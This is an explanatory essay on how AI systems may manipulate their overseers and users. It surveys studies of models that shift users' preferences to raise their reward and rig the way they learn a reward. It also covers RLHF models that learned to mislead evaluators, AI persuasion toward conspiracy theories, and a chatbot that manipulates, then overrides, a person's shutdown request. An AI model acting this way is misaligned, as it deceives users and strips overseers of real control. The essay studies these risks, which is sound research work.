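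Good arguments can be as rare as good tricks, so averaging over the overseer's possible selves can discard both. Instead of watching the advertisement, she might read a pamphlet that shows her a real flaw in how she thinks about hospitals. If only 1 in 1,000 of the pamphlets she might have read contains that argument, the 999 possible selves who never read it outvote the one who did. Christiano and colleagues have a partial answer, because the average covers only worlds that look equally good to her beforehand. She may well prefer a future in which she reads a carefully argued pamphlet to one in which she watches an advertisement, and then the two don't belong in the same average. This protects the kinds of teaching she already knows how to recognise, but not an argument that looked no more promising than the other 999 pamphlets until she had read it.

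### When most possible selves are wrong

Christiano and colleagues note that their example of an atmosphere that slowly deranges people is also a problem for averaging. Since an observer can't see the damage, futures with different mixtures of gases would all look equally good in advance. If the AI considers 1,000 mixtures and 990 of them derange people, the average will mostly reflect deranged conclusions, and the sane ones will be treated as outliers. Averaging discounts judgments that arise only under special conditions, whether those conditions corrupt reasoning or make it possible.

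To fix this, Christiano and colleagues treat the average as a default that arguments can override. One such argument is that a situation resembles the environment to which people are adapted. The AI could use this argument without knowing why an unfamiliar atmosphere harms people. They think fairly simple reasoning would be enough, because the harm from an atmosphere, unlike a marketer's influence, involves no attempt to outwit anyone.

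This works well for air, since we know what people have breathed throughout their history. It is less helpful for schools, newspapers and conversations. For most of human history hardly anyone could read, but nobody would prefer an illiterate overseer because her circumstances were more typical. We know that literacy improves judgment, though it is historically unusual, because we already have a view of what good judgment is. We would need the same kind of view to decide whether talking to a highly capable AI is more like learning to read or like breathing bad air.

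### Judges from another future

Averaging doesn't stop an AI from making people easily pleased. To prevent that, Christiano and colleagues have a person in one future judge the others, a rule they also apply to the chain of delegates. They describe this as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Everitt proposed in 2018. In decoupled reinforcement learning, an agent gets feedback on situations other than the one it is in.

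Suppose an AI can either make a town richer or make its residents easily pleased. The richer residents would rate their own future 7 out of 10, and the easily pleased ones would rate theirs 10, so if residents rate their own future, the AI scores best by making them easily pleased. Suppose instead that each group questions the AI about the other group's future and then rates it. The richer residents might give the easily pleased future a 2, and the easily pleased residents might give the richer future anything from 5 to 10. Making the town richer then scores higher even at the low end of that range, because the AI can no longer raise a future's score by changing the people in it.

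This is probably the most useful practical idea in ARC's discussion of manipulation, and it doesn't require anyone to define an uninfluenced person. But it protects only against influence that differs between the futures. If an AI has already spent a year teaching the overseer to think of hospitals in terms of cost per patient, she will carry that attitude into every future that starts from today, and each of her future selves will use it to judge the others.

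### Someone else's influence

Suppose a company wants to buy the hospital's site and fills the local paper with false stories about the hospital. Without the AI, the overseer would have believed the stories and approved the closure. Instead, the AI shows her that they are false, and she rejects the closure. If the standard is what she would have judged without the AI, her approval is the untampered judgment and the AI has led her away from it. Using her judgment from just before the AI spoke gives the same result if she had already read the stories. Christiano and colleagues refuse to presume that whatever would have happened by default is best, because the default may include other skilled manipulators.

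We could try to remove the company's influence as well. Carroll and colleagues do something like this for users whom earlier recommender systems have changed. They train one model to infer from a user's later choices what her preferences were when she joined the platform, and another to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. This is a sensible way to undo the effects of one known system, but years of watching television and talking to friends had already influenced the preferences she had when she joined.

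If we also remove the newspaper, we have to decide whether to remove the doctor who wrote to it in the hospital's defence. The definition of the baseline excludes "any manipulator", so we should presumably keep the doctor and remove the company. But that requires us to tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion, which is what we wanted the baseline for. Removing only the influence of AI systems would avoid this circularity, but the overseer would then lose every true belief she got from an AI and keep every false one she got from a person.

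One might combine two baselines and ask what she would judge if no AI had influenced her but she knew all the relevant facts. This restores the ambulance times and removes the false stories. It is the best way to keep the baseline from discarding useful corrections, at least factual ones. But someone would still have to present the facts to her in some order, and Clara and Nadia reached opposite verdicts when no AI had spoken to either of them.

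### What would have happened otherwise

"Without the AI" can also mean several things. A recommender's designers could compare it with random items, with the newest items first, or with no platform at all, and users' preferences might develop differently in each case. If the AI hadn't spent an hour talking to the overseer, she might have spent it with a colleague who favours the closure or a resident who opposes it. Everitt and colleagues' safe policy is easy to choose on a grid, where the agent can stand next to the user and do nothing. But an assistant that stays silent when the overseer asks a question may still affect her, for example if she then turns to a worse source.

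Even after someone has chosen a default, it can be hard to find out what would have happened under it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't generally measure the effects their objective needs when those effects extend over more than one step. The objective combines the world in which the AI acted with the mind the person would have had if the AI hadn't acted, and nobody can observe that combination. Researchers can calculate it in a simulator, where they control every variable, but for real people they have to rely on assumptions. ARC has a similar worry. An AI that considers many actions already has to predict what would follow from each of them, but it is harder to say what would have happened if another agent, itself weighing several options, had chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues think this may well remain an open problem even if someone finds a way to elicit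 latent knowledge.

An uninfluenced overseer may have no verdict on the most complicated plans. If only the AI understands a plan well enough to explain it, she can't know what the plan is without hearing from the AI. We could let the AI describe the plan and exclude only its attempts to persuade her, but any description short enough for her to read leaves things out, and those omissions can decide her answer.

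The baseline also gets harder to apply as AI becomes a normal part of people's lives. An overseer who first used an AI at forty may have written down what she thought before then. If she had instead learned to read from an AI tutor, she would have no such record, and asking what she would think without the tutor would mean imagining that a different teacher had taught her to think differently.

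## What happens when an AI is told to optimize for one of these baselines?

Suppose developers choose one of the three baselines despite its problems and train an AI to score well by it. The AI may find unintended ways to score well, just as the search in the SmartVault finds fake videos. Some of these involve changing the person, so to study them we need a model in which the AI's actions can affect how she judges.

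### Putting the person inside the model

A standard Markov decision process has one reward function, which never changes. In the paper about Alice's diet and Bob's conspiracy theories, Carroll and colleagues let it vary. Besides the state of the world $s$, their model has a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action $a$ can change both, with probabilities

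$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

The same event now has several scores, one from each version of the person. If one plan is best according to every version she could become, the AI should presumably follow it. When there is no such plan, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which version's scores count.

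Bob's case is ambiguous in this sense. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy theories or leaves him alone. Ordinary Bob gives −100 to a step with conspiracy theories and +10 to a step without them. Bob the believer gives +100 to the first and −100 to the second. One exposure makes him a believer, and one step without exposure turns him back. Suppose Bob starts as ordinary Bob and the AI has three steps. The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, the baseline each comes closest to, and the totals for exposing Bob at every step and for never exposing him.

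| Objective | Who scores each step | Closest baseline | Expose | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | None | +100 | +30 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | None | +300 | +30 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Uninfluenced human, fixed by date | −300 | +30 |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the AI | Uninfluenced human | −300 | +30 |
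| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is, but the AI may not alter how he develops | Uninfluenced human, used as a limit | Not allowed | +30 |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is, for the next step only | None | −100 | +10 |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers pick | Informed or reflective human | −300 or +300 | +30 or −300 |
| ParetoUD | Every version Bob could become | None | Not allowed | Allowed |

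Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows only plans that every version of the person rates at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. From these, it picks a plan that can't be made better for any version without becoming worse for another.

Under real-time reward, the first exposure loses 100 points and the next two earn 100 each, so the AI makes Bob a believer. With only two steps it would leave him alone, because exposing him twice scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period come close to optimizing real-time reward. Final reward is worse still, because an AI would convert Bob even with only one step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

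The argument that the AI should convert Bob because these numbers measure how good his life is assumes that scores from different versions of him can be added up on one scale. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the scores would depend on how people expected the AI to use them. Ordinary Bob could protect himself by reporting −1,000 instead of −100, the believer could answer with +10,000, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

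### What protects Bob can harm someone else

Initial reward protects ordinary Bob, but if he is already a believer when the AI meets him, the AI earns 300 points by keeping him a believer. If he recovers by chance, the AI draws him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In a more realistic example, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie wants while he still endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to doubt them. Asking him again every month wouldn't necessarily help, because the chatbot may already have made sure that he gives the same answer.

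Natural shifts reward leaves room for the doubts that Charlie would have had anyway. It still fails in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and an AI could motivate him to start. As a poet he would be miserable and would rate each step of his life at −10. Without the AI he would have gone on longing to be a poet, so the uninfluenced Derek gives poetry a high score, and the AI talks the real Derek into it. Its target is a Derek whom it never influenced, and it hits this target by changing the real one. (Some people would say that Derek's ambition matters more than his happiness. Carroll and colleagues judge the outcome undesirable, but accept that readers may disagree with their verdicts.)

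Privileged reward has the same weakness. Suppose we somehow knew what the overseer would judge best after long reflection, and trained an AI to bring it about. This objective doesn't require the AI to make the real overseer more reflective. If she resists the plan her wiser self would choose, the AI may score higher by making her more docile. So even a correct baseline doesn't protect the overseer if it is used only to score outcomes.

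The two objectives that most strictly forbid unwanted influence also forbid most other influence. In most of the paper's examples, constrained real-time reward only allows the AI to leave people alone. ParetoUD allows only inaction for both Bob and Derek. This would be a serious drawback in a tutor or therapist, since people use them in order to change.

ParetoUD doesn't always prevent questionable influence either. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. Every version of him rates this at least as highly as being left alone, so ParetoUD allows it. His original self scores the new habit 0, up from −1, but his frightened self scores it −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

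"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" concludes that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. The paper argues by counterexample, which is enough to show that an objective isn't safe everywhere, but not how often a real system would fail. The examples assume that the AI knows the reward function of every version of a person and exactly how its actions change those functions, so better measurement of people's preferences wouldn't remove the problem.

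A last example suggests why no formula of this kind will work. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. Once energised, she scores being nudged +100, even for times when she is tired, and being left alone −100. These scores are the same as Bob's. If we think the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, an objective that depends only on the scores and how they change must get one of them wrong.

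A defender could reasonably object that the model leaves out what matters, for example that the conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. The designers would then have to supply those judgments themselves. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could do this for everything an AI might encounter on, say, a social media platform, where any choice of content has some influence.

### Choosing which parent to ask

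In practice an AI has to learn a person's reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that act on a reward function while still learning it. Such an agent can gain by steering its learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

The main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it earns a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1. Whether the child can cheat depends on what the parents would say.

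Suppose the child knows that the parents agree with each other, but not which career they favour. Asking either one then reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. Formally, let $h$ be everything the agent does and observes, and let $\mu$ be a possible environment. Learning is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment so that

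$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's experience then changes its beliefs about the right reward function only by helping it learn which environment it is in, just as an owner learns from a working camera where the diamond is.

Suppose instead that the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can now choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the agent's actions change the reward function it can expect to end up with. If no policy changes this expectation, the process is unriggable.

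When each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process meets only one of the two conditions. It is unriggable, because the child expects even odds of either career whomever they ask. But in one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain that banking is right, so banking must be right in every environment that fits this answer, including this one. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" must conclude that medicine is right in this environment too. No rule $\eta$ can satisfy both requirements, so there was no fact about the right career before the child asked.

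This can matter even though the odds are fair. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule to get the point if its opponent wins instead. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

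An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. The converse is only partly true. If the set of possible environments is large enough, an unriggable process is equivalent in expectation to an uninfluenceable one.

With a riggable process, an agent may even choose something that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the parents are certain to disagree, as before, but the mother now lives far away, and the train fare to visit her reduces the reward by 1 point whichever career the child ends up with.

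| Whom the child asks | Value by the banker's standard | Value by the doctor's standard | Standard the child adopts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both standards, since it saves the fare. The child still visits the mother because that raises the score from 1 to 9. Similarly, an AI that could win the overseer's approval by closing the hospital might spend part of the hospital's money on persuading her, even if that waste was bad by both her old and new values.

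An informed human is a riggable target if her verdict depends on the order in which she learns the facts. An AI that decides whether she reads the surgical records first, as Clara did, or visits the families first, as Nadia did, can influence her verdict, just as it could influence the answer by choosing which parent to ask. The uninfluenced human is a better target because the AI's real actions can't change what she would have judged without it. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

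But an uninfluenceable target may not be a good one. If a coin flip that the AI can't affect determines what the overseer reads first, the AI can only learn the result, so the process is uninfluenceable, but her verdict is as arbitrary as before. The condition also doesn't stop the AI from changing her, since it only keeps the AI from influencing what it learns about her.

### An AI that decodes what it has distorted

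*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example in which an AI finds out what a person wants and mistreats her anyway. A chatbot is trained to keep people talking. Some people value the conversation, while others would be better off without it. The person either asks the chatbot to shut down or lets it continue, and the chatbot can manipulate or disobey this request.

The chatbot could leave the person alone and do as she asks, which gives her an expected utility of 1/2 in Carey and Everitt's model, where 0 is neutral. It could also manipulate her and then do the opposite of what she requests. Because it knows how its manipulation distorts her requests, it can infer her real values from them. If she wants to stop, the manipulation makes her say "go on", and the chatbot shuts down. Both policies are shutdown aligned, Carey and Everitt's term for a policy under which the AI shuts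 down whenever the person would be better off that way.

This is similar to Christiano's correction for manipulation, in which an AI that knows about the manipulation subtracts its effect from the overseer's judgment, except that here the chatbot itself does the manipulating. Because it can correct for the distortion in its own estimate, manipulating her doesn't make it less accurate about what she wanted. If manipulation also gets the chatbot something else, such as more of her time, an objective based only on whether it shut down at the right moment gives it no reason not to manipulate her.

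Carey and Everitt show what is wrong with this by changing what the person cares about. If she only wants the chatbot to do as she says, the policy of manipulating and disobeying gives her −1, while shutting down would give her 0. They call such a policy obstructive because she can no longer get what she wants by changing her mind and saying so.

The estimate seems incomplete, since most people don't want an AI to manipulate them, and a full account of the person's values would include that. The AI then has to know what outcome she wants, how she wants it to treat her, and which kinds of influence she would count as manipulation. A correct estimate of her earlier preference about the conversation doesn't include the last two.

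Carey and Everitt's own standard requires the AI to obey, to make sure the person asks for a shutdown whenever she needs one, and to remain safe to shut down. They prove that such an AI benefits the person on average. It could still manipulate her in other ways, such as talking her into giving it more computing power while it cures cancer. The standard also still depends on what she really values (her true utility), because that determines whether she "needs" a shutdown.

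### One conversion, three verdicts

Ruth is an unbeliever whose father has just died. For eight months she talks to an AI most evenings. By the end she prays, goes to church, and asks the AI to arrange payments to the church of a tenth of her income. The AI had falsely told her that doctors had verified a miraculous healing. It had also explained an old argument that the universe must have a cause outside itself. Suppose that learning the truth about the healing would not change her mind, because the argument and the people at church matter more to her.

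| Baseline | Ruth's untampered view | Should the AI arrange the payments? | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed human | Faith, given the facts that anyone can check; if the facts include whether God exists, it depends on the answer | Yes, on the checkable facts | Accepts a change that the uninfluenced human would never have made |
| Reflective human | Faith after some ways of reflecting, unbelief after others | No settled answer | Could side with either of the others |
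| Uninfluenced human | Unbelief, if nothing else would have converted her | No | Rejects the change even if Ruth had good reason to make it |

All three baselines agree that the AI should tell Ruth its story about the healing was false, because she would want to know under any of them. They disagree about the rest of what happened in those eight months, which is what now moves her.

In the reverse case, Tom has believed all his life, talks to an AI for eight months after his father's death, and stops going to church. Without the AI's influence he would still believe, so an AI using the uninfluenced human as its baseline would keep sending his tithe to the church after he had asked it to stop. Someone who wants the AI to respect Tom's new view but not Ruth's, or the other way round, is choosing a baseline according to which conversion they like. They could avoid this by applying the same baseline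 to both cases, but the baselines themselves give no basis for choosing which one to apply.

Some of Carroll and colleagues' objectives would also change how the AI treated Ruth during the eight months. Under initial reward, it might discourage her from joining a bereavement group that met at the church, because a converted Ruth would spend her money in ways the old Ruth dislikes. Under final reward, it could earn more reward by making her so devout that she approved of everything it had done. Under ParetoUD, it would probably do nothing, because the believing and unbelieving Ruths disagree about the payments. But silence can also influence a grieving woman who asks an AI whether her father still exists in some form.

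### Governing the change instead of fixing the target

Kanwal and Tran regard ParetoUD's paralysis as a sign that robustness alone isn't enough, and that we have to say which changes in people's preferences are acceptable. In their proposal, Constructive Alignment, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her over time. They also separate the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as the framing of options, so a company that builds an addictive interface can't put all the blame on what the AI learned.

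Kanwal and Tran suggest five limits. The AI shouldn't set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against one another. When she looks back, she should endorse what happened. The AI shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast. It shouldn't add to the factual errors behind them. The less sure it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The limit on factual errors is the clearest. It rules out the false story about the healing. Kanwal and Tran sensibly restrict it to matters of fact, so an AI can't treat moral disagreement as an error to correct. It helps less with the argument about the cause of the universe, where people dispute what the evidence shows.

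The requirement that she endorse the result raises a familiar problem, because Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of the period, after the AI has influenced them. Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her diet, would meet the requirement, and so would Bob the believer. Coherence doesn't help much, because a cult can leave its members with very few inner conflicts.

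The limit on how much the AI may change someone therefore has to do most of the work, and it needs a baseline. Let $\pi$ be the AI's policy and $\pi_0$ a reference policy, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap between them at time $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the person's average preferences under the two policies. Kanwal and Tran cap this gap at each step and also cap its sum over time. With minimal intervention as the reference, this is the uninfluenced human again, used as a limit on the AI instead of as its target.

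The first of two faults in the formula as written is that it compares averages. An AI that used a coin toss to choose between pushing Ruth towards devotion and pushing her equally hard towards militant atheism would therefore show no gap. This resembles the chess example, where the expectation stayed the same although the agent had changed its own goal. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this fault.

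The sum's other fault is that it counts the gap again at every step. If an AI teaches Ruth something that shifts her preferences by 1 unit for twelve months, it uses 12 units of the allowance, while a trick that shifts them by 4 units for one month uses only 4. Unless the cap on single steps blocks the trick, the rule restricts lasting education more than brief manipulation.

Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point and acknowledge that it leaves most of the decisions to others, who must choose the reference policy, the measures of distance and error, and how much change to tolerate. They add that minimal intervention is a poor reference for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They report no experiments. Their framework also still has a fixed target, because the AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's "true experienced well-being".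 But believers and unbelievers disagree about, among other things, whether Ruth's life has gone better since her conversion.

Even so, several imperfect limits are probably safer than any one of the eight objectives, because an AI has to satisfy all of them. It couldn't just convert Ruth to win her approval at the end. It would also have to do so without misleading her about the facts or moving her too far from the reference. The limits can also guide an AI that has no view about religion. It could correct the story about the healing, tell her the best-known objections to the argument, and suggest a monthly gift she can cancel rather than a large one she can't get back.

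## How do experiments and law judge influence on people?

The AI's false story to Ruth about the healing counts as bad influence under all three baselines, because anyone can check whether doctors verified the healing. Experimenters can make a similar check by asking questions whose answers they already know and counting how often an AI misleads people. They can also measure how much an AI changes people's opinions on questions without an agreed answer, but they need another standard to judge whether the change was for the worse. The European Union has written such a standard into law.

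### Counting the wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Readers with no time limit had already determined the right answers. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, of which there were about 34.

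The training rewarded outputs that were likely to look right to a person. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two automatic judges, one trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and one trained on the general preferences of visitors to a chatbot comparison site. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that evaluators usually tried only two or three simple ones. Then 35 freelance readers and 10 students judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each passage and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

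| Task and judge used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific judge | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general judge | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the models more, but the models became hardly any more accurate. With the task-specific judge, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent as long on the passages as before and slightly longer on the programs, so laziness doesn't explain this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

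The standard here is the judgment of an informed human who has time to read the whole passage or run all the tests. It works because careful readers mostly agree about what a passage contains.

It is less clear that ordinary training produces such models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the study's code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) to fewer than 500. By their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic judges didn't see the passage. A model can't learn to answer correctly under these conditions, so it isn't surprising that it learned to give answers that only sounded correct.

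Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general judge, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the judge's score no longer rose while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, and they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that many companies also shorten inputs, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either.

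The human measurements still show that these particular models misled people, but the passage results are now weak evidence that normal training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say it has already happened in products trained on their users' ratings.

### Towards the truth and away from it

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking to an AI lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories, an effect still present two months later. This looks like a legitimate change of belief, but the same kind of conversation might also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories.

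In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
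|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when the researchers told it to support them, and belief fell by 14 points. In the first experiment, large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued against a participant's theory (16% moved by 40 points or more) than when it argued for it (7%).

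The first two rows show changes of about the same size from what each person believed before the conversation. We can call one a correction and the other a deception because an automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. So the experiment measures change from a person's earlier belief, but we judge that change by what an informed human would believe.

The participants were poor judges of which kind of influence they had met. In the first experiment, those who talked to the misleading AI rated its arguments as slightly stronger, 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84, and the two groups found the AI about equally unbiased. (When the researchers pooled all the conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, ratings somewhat favoured the AI that argued against the theories.)

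Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its misleading effect by about two thirds, partly because it then often ended up arguing against the theory. But it could still mislead people with mostly true claims. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory still raised belief in it by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and 5 in the third.

The researchers corrected the false claims right after each experiment. In the first one, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. That is reassuring, but it required someone who knew which claims were false. Because the corrections came so soon, the study also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

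People's private beliefs sometimes differed from what they were willing to endorse in public. Arguments against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory had much less effect on posting, even when they came from models that had moved private belief by 20 points or more. A study that measured only public endorsement would have missed much of the misleading influence.

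### Opinions without an answer key

An overseer's view of a hospital closure is more like a political opinion than a belief about the moon landing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much written conversations changed people's agreement, rated from 0 to 100, with ten British policy proposals. Participants talked to an AI or a human persuader, while a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Including a later test of charitable giving, the research covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

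Compared with the control group, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points in the first two experiments. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points, the canvassers by 6.9 and the members of the public by 4.7. Eight hours of coaching raised the debaters' effect to 9.7 points, although that gain could have been chance. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. In the donation test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a canvasser.

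These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

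Random assignment lets experimenters use the control group to estimate how people would have judged, on average, without being influenced, though not what any one participant would have thought without the conversation. Everitt, Farquhar and their colleagues, by contrast, had to simulate or assume what would have happened without the AI's influence.

It also doesn't show whether moving people by 14 points harmed them. Some may have learned something important about the proposal, and others may have believed a false statistic. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

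The fading doesn't necessarily mean that people never really changed their minds, since people forget good arguments too. If we judged persuasion by whether it lasts, the human persuaders would do no better than the AI, because at least as much of their effect had faded.

### Judging someone's values from a transcript

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for harmful influence in ordinary use, where it had no control group or known answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are "inauthentic to their values", or their actions don't fit their values.

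Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If an AI convinces her that the forest is scrubland, it has distorted her view of reality. If she knows what the forest is like, but the AI subtly pressures her into thinking that economic needs should override protecting it, it has distorted her value judgment. Pressure toward protecting the forest would also count, so the definition is neutral about whether the forest should be cleared.

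Influence on beliefs is judged against the truth, and influence on value judgments against a mixture of what the person would judge without the influence and what she would judge on reflection. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgment for a person's risks disempowering her, even if the substitution is well intended. This assumes that she has authentic values to discover. If Carlsmith is right that people partly create their values by choosing, she may sometimes have no existing value that would make her new judgment inauthentic.

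A transcript rarely shows what a person's authentic values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they rated how far the user hands moral questions over to the AI, from mild for occasionally asking its opinion to severe for trusting only its ethical guidance. They compare this reliance to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which creates an opportunity for harm but is often harmless. The measure is closer to Ammann's question of who directed the change than to any of the three baselines.

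Another Claude model did the rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the person's, but two raters picking among the four levels at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. The check shows only that people and the model apply the categories similarly, because the human raters didn't know the users' authentic values either.

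Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments was less common, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the AI had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgments.

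They rightly don't conclude from this that there weren't any. Their method can detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. Someone the AI had fully won over wouldn't do that, so the method is least likely to detect the most effective influence.

Users' own ratings don't fill this gap. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments were rated below average, as one would expect, because those signs often included regret. Users may also like handing over a decision, which isn't always a mistake. Still, developers who train on such ratings may be rewarding the conversations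 that Sharma and colleagues worry about.

### What the European ban would require someone to prove

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Its opening words, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, cover AI systems that use subliminal techniques, deliberate manipulation or deception with the aim or result of materially distorting how a person or group behaves. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the technique must also appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. The ban also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

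The condition about an informed decision draws on the informed human but requires less. A court only has to find that the technique made the person less able to decide on the basis of the facts. It doesn't have to work out what she would have decided if she had known everything. Clara and Nadia can therefore both have made informed decisions, although they disagree. But if an AI chose which of them read the surgical records first, the court would have to decide whether choosing the order of accurate information can impair someone's ability to decide.

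The condition about what the overseer would otherwise have decided uses the uninfluenced human as its baseline. By itself it would cover good advice, since an AI that corrects the ambulance times also causes a decision she would not otherwise have made. The two conditions work better together because the correction improves her ability to decide, so it does not meet the second condition.

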